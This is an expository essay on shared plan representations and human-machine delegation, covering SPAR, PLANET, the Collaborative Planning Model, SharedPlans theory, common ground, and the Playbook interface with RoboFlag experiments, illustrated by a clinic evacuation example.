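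SPAR, the Shared Planning and Activity Representation, came from a research programme run by the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Planning Initiative Shared Planning and Activity Representation* (Polyak and Tate, 1999) sets out its second version as nine core statements and seven groups of extensions. In the core, a plan relates a description of activity to a description of objectives, so every plan includes its overall purpose. Sub-activities, resources and probabilities are in the extensions. Neither the core nor the extensions include an entry for an open issue or for the reason behind a particular decision.

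Gil and Blythe's *PLANET*, by contrast, describes an ontology, a structured vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, that gives a lot of room to choices. It can hold several candidate plans for one problem and mark each as untried, rejected, feasible or selected. It also separates external constraints, which come from outside the planner, from commitments, which the planner chooses. At the clinic, the ban on the low road would be an external constraint, and the planner's decision to load the ambulance before the bus would be a commitment. A driver who wanted to change the loading order could then see that nobody had asked for it, which a single list of constraints wouldn't show unless someone added a note.

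PLANET leaves out plan execution, opponents' plans, and the beliefs and intentions of the people and programs involved. Gil and Blythe also left agents, resources, time and location to separate ontologies, because planning systems handle them differently. For an evacuation with two vehicles and a deadline, someone would have to add most of these before PLANET was of much use.

### One rich standard or a small core?

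Researchers had a strong reason to want some common representation. Gil and Blythe report that engineers usually devised a new exchange format for almost every pair of programs they connected. Connecting ten programs this way could take 45 formats, one for each pair. With a common representation, each program needs only a translator to and from the common form, so ten programs need ten translators.

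The disagreement was over how much the common form should cover. If it covers little, most of the useful information ends up in extensions that the other program may not have. The ambulance service's software might then read the two trips from the clinic's plan but miss the limit of two stretchers. Gil and Blythe similarly argued that SPAR and PSL were so general that they would need many more extensions than PLANET to describe the three military domains in their study.

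Experience with an earlier language, KRSL, supported the case for a small core. Participants in the DARPA and Air Force programme created it in 1992 for planning, scheduling, simulation and several other kinds of software. They used it to pass information between some planning programs, including in one large demonstration, but it never had the influence they hoped for. Tate thought that its structure was too rigid and that it excluded much of what planning researchers were already doing.

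Tate (1996), in *JTF ATD Core Plan Representation Workshop*, recommended a small core of processes and activities, with extensions called partially shared views. Two hospitals that track stretcher places could share an extension for them, while a bus company without that extension could still read the core of the plan. SPAR's designers followed this approach, fixing the structure only where people who made and used plan representations already agreed and leaving newer or more specialized ideas to plug-in extensions.

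Gil and Blythe's own figures give some support to both sides. They rebuilt the plan vocabularies of three military applications on top of PLANET, and on average 82 percent of the concepts in each were special cases of concepts PLANET already had. The rich vocabulary therefore saved work. But each application used only about 31 percent of PLANET's axioms on average, so anyone who adopted it for a single purpose would take on a lot they didn't need. The 82 percent figure also probably overstates how much PLANET covers, because Gil and Blythe had already built planning tools in all three domains and counted only the definitions that gave plans their basic structure, leaving out long lists such as the individual tasks in a domain.

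### What became of the standards

SPAR's history shows how hard it was to agree even on a core. Its managers proposed it in August 1997 as a practical representation with considerably more detail than earlier efforts. The version released that October also tried to allow for the representation to change over many years. Tate (2004), who had chaired the work, recalled in a mailing-list message that this "went down like a lead brick". He came from databases, where people ask how they will get their data out in 30 years, but his colleagues didn't yet have one shared ontology and weren't interested in managing changes to it.

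The March 1999 version was smaller, and its editors asked for comments by the end of that year. In 2004 Tate recalled that the effort had involved many person-years, heated debates and thousands of messages, and he hoped that a group then designing a language for web services would use some of the work. That same month, AIAI's *&lt;I-N-C-A&gt;* web page still listed the aim of getting SPAR, PSL and two other standards to converge on a single core model of activity.

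PLANET remained a research resource, and its project page, *Planet*, offered copies by email. PSL became an international standard. PDDL became the normal input language for planning research, where competition entrants all needed to read the same problem files. It probably spread because it did a small job that many researchers needed done. None of these efforts produced a single plan representation for everybody, and new efforts keep appearing. The *Draft Standard for Robot Task Representation* (2023), from the international engineering association IEEE, is meant to define shared terms for tasks, including for planners that work with hierarchies.

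### The Collaborative Planning Model

The Collaborative Planning Model (CPM) is one of the few shared representations that researchers have tried with experienced planners. A team from IBM, Honeywell, Boeing and British and American defence laboratories developed it for military planning, drawing on general concepts from I-N-OVA and PLANET. It represents objectives, tasks, resources and constraints, along with the planners' assumptions, decisions and reasons. Military staffs usually passed on only the finished text and diagrams, and the team hoped that including the assumptions, decisions and reasons would help planners understand one another's work.

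In September 2008 the team ran a first exercise, which it reported in 2009. One planner wrote the main plan for an armoured brigade that had to cross a river, then handed parts of it to two others. These two worked separately, each with a different program that experimenters operated for them. IBM had built one program and Honeywell the other, and their only common guide was the formal definition of CPM. The researchers wanted to find out whether CPM could express the plans, carry them between the programs and help detect conflicts over resources. They watched the planners and noted where the representation fell short, but didn't measure speed, plan quality or understanding.

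The programs could read each other's plans and merge the smaller plans into the main one, though a timing inconsistency in one of them remained unresolved. Three difficulties during the exercise are more informative than this result:

- The main plan gave one task a start time that made no sense to the planner who received it, because nobody had recorded the reason. He worked out that a deception elsewhere had to come first. He was right, but the researchers warned that such a guess could go wrong in a more complex plan.
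- The same planner wanted to call in reserves only if he met more enemy forces than expected. Neither CPM nor his program could express a conditional task, so he dropped the idea and assumed that the enemy would be where the main plan put them. The limits of the representation had changed the plan. The team later added "decision points" to CPM for such cases.
- The other planner entered the earliest start and latest end of his tasks but no minimum durations. As far as the software was concerned, a task might take no time at all, and a task of zero length can always be fitted in without a conflict. He had typical durations in mind but had never formally entered them.

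*Lessons Learned from an Evaluation of a Shared Representation* (Dorneich, Mott and colleagues, 2012) describes a later exercise with planners in Britain and the United States. A British colonel and a British major each filled one planning role, and an American major filled two. They worked with paper, pencil and maps while experimenters entered their plans into three different programs. The planners completed a brigade plan, a plan for artillery support and two battalion-level plans, and the researchers merged all four.

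American and British planners used some of the same words differently. The American planner also wanted more detail than his British colleague expected, including the depth of a river crossing. Dorneich and colleagues suggested linking each nation's military terms to more general CPM concepts, so that planners could keep their own vocabulary.

The researchers also became convinced that recorded reasons were central to planning. One of them found the brigade plan much easier to understand, remember and criticize once he had the reasons for it, and the team had the impression that the planners used the recorded links between tasks to help them think. This evidence is weak because it consists of the impressions of people evaluating their own system. No comparison group planned without CPM, and nobody tested whether the planners understood one another's plans correctly.

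Because experimenters entered the plans, clumsy software did not spoil the test of the representation, but planners were also spared the work of recording their reasons. In the 2008 exercise, one planner explained his decisions aloud almost continuously, perhaps only because he had to tell an experimenter what to enter. The researchers noted that planners in real operations are usually short of time and concentrate on the plan itself, without writing down their reasons.

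## When do a person and a machine mean the same thing by a plan?

The British and American officers who tested CPM used the same plan format but still used some words differently. "Sharing" a plan may mean only that both readers use the same format, so that each can open and edit what the other wrote. It may also mean that both give the plan's terms the same meaning, or that, in addition, each knows that the other understands them the same way.

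A common format doesn't guarantee a common meaning. The ACT planner and executor treated "Wait-Until" differently. Readers can also agree on a meaning without knowing that they agree. The manager and the ambulance driver may both take "out by 18:00" to mean that the last patient is inside the school by then. If the manager isn't sure the driver reads it this way, she still has to phone him to check.

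### A test for agreement

The test below isn't Tate's, but it follows from his description of a plan as a set of constraints. Let E be the set of all executions, or complete courses of action, that are possible in the situation. Each reader r turns a plan P into a set:

```
A_r(P) = { e ∈ E : r accepts e as carrying out P }

Agreement:  A_person(P) = A_machine(P)
```

The manager accepts an execution if she would say it carried out the plan once she knew exactly what happened. The program accepts an execution if the execution is a solution in its model. Two readers agree when they accept exactly the same executions, even if one reads a diagram and the other a file.

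Equality is more than the manager needs if she only wants to hand the job over. Let D be the set of executions that the program might actually produce. Her condition is:

```
Safe delegation:  D ≠ ∅  and  D ⊆ A_person(P)
```

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If the condition holds, she accepts whatever the program does. If some execution in D lies outside her set, the program may carry out one she doesn't accept. D must not be empty, because otherwise a program that never does anything would pass. A program that keeps to its own model produces only executions in A_machine(P), so it is enough for that set to lie within hers, which may be larger.

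Suppose the manager types only "evacuate the clinic", without mentioning the school, and the clinic has an upper floor.

| The program accepts | The manager accepts | Do they agree? | Can she delegate safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School only | School only | Yes | Yes |
| School or upstairs | School only | No | No |
| School only | School or upstairs | No | Yes |
| Upstairs only | School only | No | No |

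In the second row, a planner that prefers short plans will send everybody upstairs, leaving the manager's patients stranded above the water. In the third row, nothing the program does will surprise her, because the one-way condition protects her from unwanted actions. But the condition does not prevent missed options. If the ambulance breaks down, the program will report that no plan exists, although she would gladly have used the stairs.

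The answers also depend on the building. In a one-storey clinic, E contains no executions that go upstairs, so the differences in the first three rows disappear. A company that tested its program only in such clinics would conclude that everyone meant the same thing by "evacuate".

The direction of the condition depends on who relies on whom. If the program has booked the school's only ramp around the driver's arrival, everything the driver might do has to be among the things the program planned for. When each side relies on the other, both inclusions have to hold, which means equality.

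The one-way condition can also be easier to check. Totally ordered methods work like the rules of a grammar, and textbook results on grammars imply that no algorithm can always tell whether two sets of methods permit the same plans. A program can check some limits, such as "no vehicle takes the low road", by reading a plan once with a fixed amount of memory. If all the manager's limits are of this kind and the problem has no variables, an algorithm can always decide whether every plan the methods permit obeys them. Even then, no algorithm can always decide whether the methods permit every plan that the limits allow, which equality would also require. Without recursion, as in the clinic's model, the sets of plans are finite and both checks are possible.

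In practice, the hard part is determining the manager's set. If she has never thought about the stairs, she has no settled answer until somebody asks her. Nobody can ask her about every execution, so a program has to pick the doubtful ones to ask about.

### Differences that don't matter for the task

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) approaches the same problem through psychology. Its example is a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The requester imagines bold shapes and little text, but the AI agent produces bright colours and cartoons, which also fit the request. Each side has built a "situated conceptual frame", which the paper defines as having eight components: the attributes that seem relevant, their possible values, the preferred values, relations between elements, constraints, the directions in which to optimize, the importance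 of each element, and the broader concepts that organize the rest. Conceptual misalignment is a difference between two such frames built for the same task.

This helps show why two sets of executions differ. If the program and the manager both consider the destination but prefer different ones, they differ in a value. If only the manager has thought about electricity for the oxygen machines, the program's frame lacks an attribute. Telling the program "not upstairs" would fix this choice but wouldn't add the missing attribute, so the program might next choose a school without power.

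Subramonyam and colleagues call alignment between frames "task-sufficient" when the remaining differences have no consequences for the joint activity. They note that a small disagreement about a safety requirement can matter more than a large one about peripheral associations, but they give no formula for "sufficient". The one-way condition provides one for delegation, though it is cruder because it only sorts executions into acceptable and unacceptable, ignoring how much better one acceptable evacuation may be than another. Subramonyam and colleagues developed their framework through reading, worked examples and more than 200 hours of discussion, and ran no experiment to test whether people who use it understand each other better.

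### What gives EVACUATE its meaning

The manager sees the word "evacuate" on her screen and assumes that the program uses the same idea of it as she does. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) warned his colleagues about this assumption. They were giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts his argument that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and should instead call it G0034 and see if he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, repeats another of his examples, a network in which HAPPINESS is a kind of STATE-OF-MIND, which looks much less impressive when STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073.

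Here is the clinic's two-trip method after the same treatment:

```
(:method g2
  :parameters (?a ?b ?c ?d - g7)
  :task (g1 ?a ?b ?c ?d)
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (g3 ?a ?b)
    (g3 ?c ?d)))
```

If someone consistently renames everything in the model, the planner can still find the same plans, because it doesn't use the meanings of the English words. But the manager, who relied on those words, can no longer read the plan.

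The only meaning the program has is what remains after the renaming. Methods determine which ways of doing a task count as doing it. This matters most for a compound task like EVACUATE, which has no effects of its own. If a programmer adds a method that moves everybody upstairs, the task's meaning changes for the planner, but the label on the manager's screen stays the same. Preconditions and effects similarly determine what a primitive task means. For the planner, "load" is any action that needs a free place in the vehicle and uses it up.

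This structure still doesn't tie the model to patients. Without the names, it could equally describe a removal firm with four pianos and a van that holds two. Sensors and tools connect the model to this clinic. A signal from the ambulance makes "the ambulance is at the clinic" true in the program's records, and an instruction to load produces a message on the driver's display. If the signal comes from another ambulance, the plan will be wrong no matter how carefully someone wrote the methods.

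Language models are a partial exception to McDermott's test. They have learned from text how people use "evacuate", so replacing the word with G0034 would change what they do. This gives them an advantage over a planner that treats the word as an arbitrary token. But general usage doesn't settle what this manager means by the word, since emergency planners also use "vertical evacuation" for moving people to upper floors. A language-model agent also needs accurate links to the world, because general information about ambulances doesn't include where a particular one is.

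Mitchell extends the warning to the names of tests. Calling a benchmark "reading comprehension" can lead people to conclude that a program with a high score understands what it reads, when it may have learned statistical shortcuts. Similarly, a high score on a test of "evacuation planning" would be little evidence that a program can plan for stairs unless some of the buildings in the test had them.

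### Concepts that planners leave out

Even a planner with well-grounded terms may lack the ones people use. The AI researcher Andrew Gordon criticized planning systems for their "representational agnosticism", meaning that they work with almost any symbols and place few restrictions on what those symbols describe. Gordon thought this created a gap between the systems and the people who might want their help with everyday planning. People understand goal-directed behaviour through concepts such as commitment, opportunity, threat, prevention, postponement and interference, and he argued that cooperation would require representations closer to this common-sense understanding. He recognized that this was difficult because there are very many such concepts and they are hard to define.

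Suppose the manager says, "Let's postpone moving the filing cabinets." A planner can schedule the cabinets after the patients, but that captures only the order. Somebody who postpones a job usually expects to return to the decision, and perhaps to drop the job if time runs out. I-N-C-A could keep that question as an open issue, but the definition of agreement above leaves it out. The manager and the program could accept the same executions while only she regarded the cabinets as undecided, and the difference would matter when the plan had to change.

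### Plans as beliefs and commitments

Some theorists hold that a shared plan consists of people's beliefs and intentions, so a document could at most describe it. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner proposed such a theory, SharedPlans, in 1990 to explain how people collaborate in dialogue. They started from Martha Pollack's account of a single person's plan. Someone who plans to do something, in that account, believes that certain actions would amount to doing it and that she can perform each of them. She also intends to perform each action and to do the whole by doing the parts. Grosz and Sidner extended this to two agents by adding mutual belief, in which each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on.

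Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, found three faults in the original. It covered only group activities that split directly into actions by individuals, it handled incomplete knowledge poorly, and it did not commit the partners to each other's success. In their revised version, a group with a collaborative plan must have:

- mutual belief in a recipe for the action, which may be incomplete
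- individual intentions that the whole action be done
- individual intentions that the other members succeed in their parts
- individual or collaborative plans for the parts.

The theory distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. In an example from Grosz and Kraus, Kate and Dan cook dinner together, with Kate making the appetizer and Dan the lasagne. Only Dan can intend to make the lasagne, and because he intends to, he has to work out how. Kate intends that he be able to make it. She doesn't have to plan his cooking or know its details, but she can't adopt a conflicting intention, such as using the only pan when he needs it, and she may end up helping him.

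The clinic's plan document could contain every activity and constraint, and the people following it could still lack the intention that the evacuation succeed. Suppose the bus driver has completed her assigned steps by delivering the walking patients to the school, then hears that the clinic has too few people to carry the last two stretchers. If she intends that the evacuation succeed, she'll think of driving a porter back to help, but if she has only read and followed the plan, she'll consider her work done.

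Grosz and Kraus also allow a group to contract out part of the work. Kate and Dan can hire somebody to redo their floors, and hiring then replaces the floor work in their recipe. A manager who hires a bus for one trip might need only this kind of arrangement with its driver, so not everyone who carries out part of a plan has to be a full partner in it.

Grosz and Kraus's theory reduces collaboration to what individuals believe and intend, without assuming a group mind. This matters for software because programs from different makers can each meet a specification for individuals, whereas a group mental state would seem to require designing all the members together. Grosz and Kraus offered the theory as a standard for designing agents and didn't claim that it fully described human collaboration. Other philosophers thought collaboration required more than intentions. *The Dynamics of Intention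 in Collaborative Activity* describes Margaret Gilbert's view that a joint commitment creates obligations, so a driver who quietly left the group would have wronged the others as well as changed her mind.

### Common ground

Research on conversation adds that people need to judge what others know. In a chapter called *Common ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that people can base joint action only on information they think the others share. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses "grounding" for the process by which speakers establish that a listener has understood them. This process differs between face-to-face conversation, letters and calls to directory assistance.

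People can agree on a plan and still fail to coordinate. Suppose the plan says only that the nurse and the driver will load the stretchers at one of the clinic's two doors. Both accept loading at either door, so their sets of executions are equal, but he may park at the front while she waits at the back. The manager can add "use the back door", but if the nurse sees the change and can't tell whether the driver has seen it, she still doesn't know where to go. Showing the same document on both their screens doesn't solve this, because neither can see the other reading it.

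Gary Klein, whose fire commanders Tate compared with planners, later worked on this problem. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argued that teams depend on being able to predict one another's attitudes and actions. Common ground makes this possible, and it rests on a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to help with coordination. If the ambulance gets a flat tyre, a driver who keeps to the compact will call the clinic, even if the plan doesn't tell him to.

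Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) thought even common ground was too narrow. They wrote that in realistically complex circumstances people share activities "and not merely concepts", and they added communities of practice, social capital and human development to the analysis. On this view, two nurses who have worked together for years coordinate through habits and trust that no plan format records.

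### Can a shared representation meet these demands?

The case for a common representation can start with Grosz and Kraus's requirement that members mutually believe in a recipe. To do that, they need some way to identify which recipe they all believe in. A common representation gives them something definite to refer to and correct, even when the recipe is incomplete and has open issues. Software can also record that the driver has confirmed the version with the back door and show this to the nurse, which gives both of them good evidence about what the other knows.

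The defender can also avoid arguing about whether software has beliefs. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues use "common ground" to mean "operational alignments" between a user and an AI agent, such as shared estimates of the current state of the world. They don't suggest that agents understand as people do. They do insist on checking each side's understanding, because an agent may misinterpret or ignore even a clearly stated preference. For the clinic, displaying "evacuate to the school" therefore isn't enough, and the manager should be able to ask whether the upper floor would count.

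Geib, George and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Architecture for Common Ground in Collaboration*, show how a formal plan can help a machine infer what people leave unsaid. In their search-and-rescue example, one player asks for someone to move the victim in Room 23, and another silently picks the victim up. An assistant should take it as common ground that the second player is complying, and can then supply the destination. Their program makes such inferences by matching observed actions against a grammar of plans. It can recognize two plans whose steps alternate, which would matter at the clinic, where a nurse might lock up medicines between two trips with a stretcher. Geib and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and haven't measured how well it works in practice. They also say that common ground is too rich to communicate fully, so talk has to supplement each member's own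 reasoning.

The reply is weakest on commitment. A designer can write some commitment into the plan as duties, such as "if loading isn't finished by 17:30, call the manager", but these cover only the problems that somebody foresaw. The bus driver's offer to fetch a porter came from caring about the outcome, and a designer can't list every such offer in advance. A manager who delegates a well-defined job can do without this commitment if the one-way condition holds. But a team that has to improvise needs members, human or artificial, who will act for the common goal in situations the plan doesn't cover.

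### Testing agents that divide tasks as people do

*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) tested whether agents work better with people if they divide a task into parts that people recognize. The test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks earn 20 points for each soup they serve within a time limit. The paper's agent, HA², has a "Manager" that chooses among 12 subtasks (including one for "unknown"), such as picking up an onion or placing it in the pot, and a "Worker" that makes the individual moves. The two baseline agents chose moves directly. One, BCP, had trained with a partner that imitated human play, and the other, FCP, with partners of varying skill. The researchers trained one version of HA² with each kind of partner, and trained every agent for 48 hours on the same type of processor.

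The researchers first paired the agents with three unfamiliar artificial partners: a skilled one, one that imitated people, and one that moved at random. They then recruited people online. After exclusions, 47 compared HA² with BCP and 24 compared it with FCP. Each person played 80-second rounds with both agents in up to five kitchens, rated each agent and said which they preferred.

| Measure | HA² against BCP | HA² against FCP |
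|---|---|---|
| Average score with unfamiliar artificial partners | 151.6 against 102.5 | 157.0 against 133.0 |
| Share of comparisons in which people preferred HA² | 58% | 65% |
| Average score in altered kitchens, paired with a copy of itself | 111.9 against 10.6 | 127.3 against 8.7 |

With human partners, HA² scored more than 18 percent higher than the baselines overall, and the gains were significant in three of the five kitchens. People also rated it more understandable, intelligent and cooperative in both comparisons.

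The gains in the game are solid, but it is less clear that the match with human concepts caused them. The biggest difference came in the altered kitchens, where the researchers had swapped two tiles and no human was playing. A hierarchy evidently helps an agent cope with a new kitchen whether or not a person recognizes its subtasks. The Worker also received extra rewards for efficient choices, such as adding onions to the fullest pot. A fairer test would compare HA² with an equally trained hierarchical agent whose subtasks made no sense to people. The closest comparison in the paper is with HiPT, another team's hierarchical agent. With human partners, HiPT scored 131 and HA² scored 165. But HiPT's training also differed, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues treat this as a comparison of whole systems.

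The ratings don't establish agreement about meaning either, because the players never saw the list of subtasks and nobody asked them what they thought the agent was trying to do. Agents trained with the human-like partner got better ratings than those trained with varied partners, even though they generally scored lower, so an agent can seem easier to work with without being more effective. Overcooked also leaves little room for the clinic's problem of whether upstairs counts, since an onion is either in the pot or it isn't.

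## How can a user give a request the machine will interpret correctly?

Unlike the Overcooked players, who couldn't instruct their partner, the clinic's manager can tell the planner what she wants. But "evacuate the clinic to the school" doesn't specify the vehicles, the roads or the order of events. Specifying every detail would mean doing the planning herself, so the planner has to fill these gaps. Under the one-way condition for safe delegation, it must fill them only in ways she accepts.

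Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed a middle way called Playbook. The name comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play that the players have all learned, and they work out their own movements. Each play in Playbook is a task in a shared task model, a hierarchy of tasks that the user and the automation both use to state and interpret requests. Playbook was meant for uncrewed military aircraft. According to *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002), each aircraft then reportedly took four or five people to control in flight, and DARPA wanted one person to control at least five.

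### What delegation requires

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller starts from how people delegate work to each other. The supervisor stays responsible for the outcome, keeps matching authority, and chooses how detailed her instructions are. The subordinate has to know the work well, and the supervisor has to know the subordinate's limits so that she can give more detailed instructions where they are needed. Delegating a task also sets the range of decisions the subordinate may make alone. The wider this range, the more work the supervisor saves.

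All of this depends on a language for giving instructions. Miller wants it to be easy to use, to work in both hurried and unhurried situations, and to refer directly to tasks, goals, constraints and the state of the world. Above all, the supervisor and subordinate must share the language.

Playbook's designers tried to guarantee correct interpretation by having the screen and the planner use the same task model. Miller and colleagues wrote that the planner's concepts of the available plays therefore "necessarily mirror those of the user". But the shared model only ensures that the screen and the planner define each play the same way. Whether the user understands the plays that way depends on what she has learned. When a commander announces a ground attack mission, trained pilots know which phases it has and which details they can settle in the air. The clinic's manager may never have trained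 with the people who wrote the model of EVACUATE, so she may understand the word differently.

### Five kinds of request

Miller distinguishes five kinds of request and gives the subordinate a specific duty for each.

| Kind of request | Example at the clinic | The subordinate's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Have all 12 patients inside the school by 18:00." | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible |
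| Plan | "Carry the stretcher patients in two ambulance trips." | Follow the plan if possible, whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible |
| Negative constraint | "Keep off the low road." | Avoid the forbidden action or state, or report that this is impossible |
| Stipulation | "A nurse must ride with the second pair." | Include the required action or state, or report that this is impossible |
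| Policy | "Getting patients out early matters more than saving the medicines." | Make the choices that score best under the policy |

The wording of a request doesn't always show which kind it is. In Miller's scheme, choosing a task from the hierarchy counts as requesting a plan, even if the task is so general that it leaves almost everything open. "Evacuate the clinic to the school" is then a plan, so the planner has to use the model's methods, which it wouldn't have to do for a goal. The difference also matters if the ambulance arrives and the school is locked. A driver with the goal of getting the patients inside has to look for a key or a window. A driver with only a plan to make two trips can deliver all four patients to the locked door and truthfully report that he followed the plan.

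Goals, plans, negative constraints and stipulations all rule out courses of action. If they rule out everything, the subordinate has to report this. A policy only ranks the courses of action that remain, and there is always a best one, even if it is terrible. A manager who gave only a policy might receive a plan that leaves two patients behind, without any warning that something had failed. Still, a policy can help in situations nobody foresaw, where more specific instructions don't apply.

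Miller's group built a policy system for a military communications network. Commanders assigned importance values in advance to different kinds of messages. For example, a request for weather information might get 0.2, but 0.8 if it came from a reconnaissance task and concerned data from a particular satellite. The program went down the list and used the first statement that matched. At the clinic, a similar policy could allocate the bus's two spare seats:

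```
nurse travelling with an oxygen patient    0.9
any other member of staff                  0.5
anyone else                                0.1
```

The order of the statements matters if they overlap. If the middle line said "any member of staff" and someone moved it to the top, a nurse with an oxygen patient would get 0.5 instead of 0.9. When a superior also had a policy, the system could use the superior's value as a ceiling or a floor, or combine the two values. If the manager valued a seat at 0.7 and the district emergency office at 0.5, a simple average would give 0.6.

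### From a chosen task to an executed plan

If someone built a Playbook for the clinic, the manager would start by choosing the evacuation from a short list of top-level plays. The model requires a destination for this task, so the program would prompt her for one, and she would click on the school on a map. Because her click answers that prompt, the program could record the school as the destination rather than, for instance, as a place to pick up a porter.

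She could now press a button labelled "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner. She could also open "move the stretcher patients" and choose a method herself. The planner checks which methods are still feasible, and the screen can hide the others or show them in grey. Here the single trip would be grey. The manager picks two trips and requires that both use the hill road, but leaves the order of the bus and the ambulance open.

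When she presses the button, the planner expands the tasks she left open, using HTN methods together with software that works out the consequences of constraints. It must keep every choice she made. If it can't complete the plan that way, it reports why, and she can withdraw a choice or find another vehicle.

Once she accepts a plan, it goes to an event-handling program, which makes small adjustments during execution and passes instructions to the software that controls the vehicles. At the clinic, the drivers would do this part.

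Hiding infeasible methods keeps the user from choosing one that won't work, but it also hides some errors in the model. If the model wrongly lists the bus as out of service, every method that uses the bus disappears, so the manager never sees the error and can't correct it. Showing these methods in grey would give her a chance to question the entry.

Miller and colleagues also pointed out that the user can stop at a higher level of the hierarchy than the automation can. A commander may want to specify a position or a speed, but the aircraft also needs flap settings. They noted that a plan fixing a flap at 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second would be out of date long before the pilots left the ground. A request is complete once the planner can work out the remaining details, which usually requires the user to specify far less than flap settings.

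In the military prototype, the user chose one of three missions, such as "Airfield Denial", and had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The user could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, but couldn't define new top-level plays. IMPACT, a later control station described in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022), uses the same method for air, ground and sea vehicles. When its operator calls for air surveillance of a building, a software agent recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel.

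### How much may the subordinate decide?

A request can specify the right task and still leave it unclear whether the planner may act without asking. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) separates three things that a supervisor hands over: a task at some level of the hierarchy, resources, and authority to decide about each. An assistant told "Get me to LAX on Monday" receives a larger task than one told which website to use and that the flight should be non-stop. But if the first assistant needs approval for every booking, he may have less freedom than the second.

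Miller proposed seven levels of authority. At the highest level, the subordinate acts without having to report. Lower down, it acts but reports what it did, acts unless the supervisor overrides it, waits for approval, only recommends, or only comments on the supervisor's own plan. At the lowest level, it has no authority. The levels can differ between parts of one job. The manager might let the planner decide the boarding order without telling her, but require her approval before it changes a road.

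The Playbook prototypes didn't offer this choice. The planner could develop any plan within the user's constraints, and it submitted the plan for approval before or during execution.

They also supported only two of the five kinds of request: plans and stipulations. Miller thought that negative constraints would need only small changes to the screen and the planner. Goals would need a richer task model, because the existing one listed tasks but not their purposes. Policies existed only in separate systems, although he thought it was clear how to combine them with the rest.

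The Playbook prototypes therefore couldn't accept instructions like the manager's most valuable one, "keep off the low road". She could stipulate the hill road instead, which has the same effect if there are only two roads. If there is a third, the stipulation rules it out too, even though she doesn't object to it.

### Finding an utterance's place in the plan

Picking tasks from menus is slow, and people under pressure usually prefer to talk. Two research systems from the 1990s showed how a program could use a hierarchy of tasks to interpret what a user says. Charles Rich and Candace Sidner built Collagen at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, basing it on Grosz and Sidner's SharedPlans theory. George Ferguson and James Allen led the work on TRIPS at the University of Rochester. Its users spoke to the program to plan an evacuation of Pacifica, the fictitious island in Tate's 1993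 paper.

Collagen keeps a plan tree, which holds the tasks the user and the program are working on, and a record of which task they are discussing. It interprets an utterance by looking for a way the utterance could contribute to that task. The utterance might propose or complete a step, choose a method, name the person who will do something, or supply a missing detail. If none of these fits, Collagen looks for another task the utterance could belong to.

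Suppose the manager and such a program are discussing the ambulance's second trip, and the program asks which road to take. She answers, "The hill road." The program can interpret these three words, which aren't a request by themselves, because the tree has an empty place for the road on that drive. It fills in the road and replies that the second pair will be inside the school by 17:50. She then says, "The night nurse has the key." The ambulance trip doesn't involve a key, so the program looks further up the tree and finds "secure the medicines", which still needs somebody to lock the cupboard. It assigns the nurse to do that and moves the conversation to that task.

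A statement can also be a request, depending on the plan. "The low road is flooding" is a request for a new route only if the plan uses that road.

This method can also attach an utterance to the wrong part of the plan. The manager may have meant the hill road for every vehicle, but the program applied it only to the second ambulance trip, so the bus may still take the low road. The remark about the nurse fits two tasks if the bus also needs a key. A program can reduce the risk by naming the part of the plan in its reply: "Hill road for the second ambulance trip. For the bus as well?" The manager can easily answer that, but she would have no way to notice the mistake if the program just replied "OK".

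A fluent language model can make the same mistake, whereas Playbook avoids it by having the user choose the task before giving the details. However, this gives the user a narrower vocabulary. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, noted that people and automation can share a language in such systems, but the doctrine, jargon and tactics of the domain limit what they can express.

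### The RoboFlag experiments

When Miller described Playbook's architecture in 2005, his group hadn't yet tested the prototypes rigorously with users. Most of the early evidence comes from a simplified version of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which an operator leads a team of robots against an equal number of opponents. In manual control, the operator sends a robot to a chosen place (a waypoint). With plays, the robots carry out a programmed behaviour, such as circling in defence or patrolling the border.

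In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) reported three experiments with up to eight robots per operator. In Experiment 1, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In Experiment 2, operators did better with both plays and manual control than with a single form of control, though their workload rose slightly.

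*The Effects of Levels of Automation in the Human Control*, by Squire, Galster and Parasuraman, gives detailed figures for an experiment with the same design as Experiment 2. Their group's first RoboFlag study, in 2003, had not compared Playbook with purely manual or purely automated control. This time, nine people each played 45 games, five for every combination of three forms of control and three opponent strategies. After each game, they rated their workload and their situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, from 0 to 100.

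| Control available | Average game time | Average situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Plays only | 69.7 seconds | 70.6 |
| Manual only | 54.1 seconds | 82.0 |
| Both | 50.8 seconds | 70.8 |

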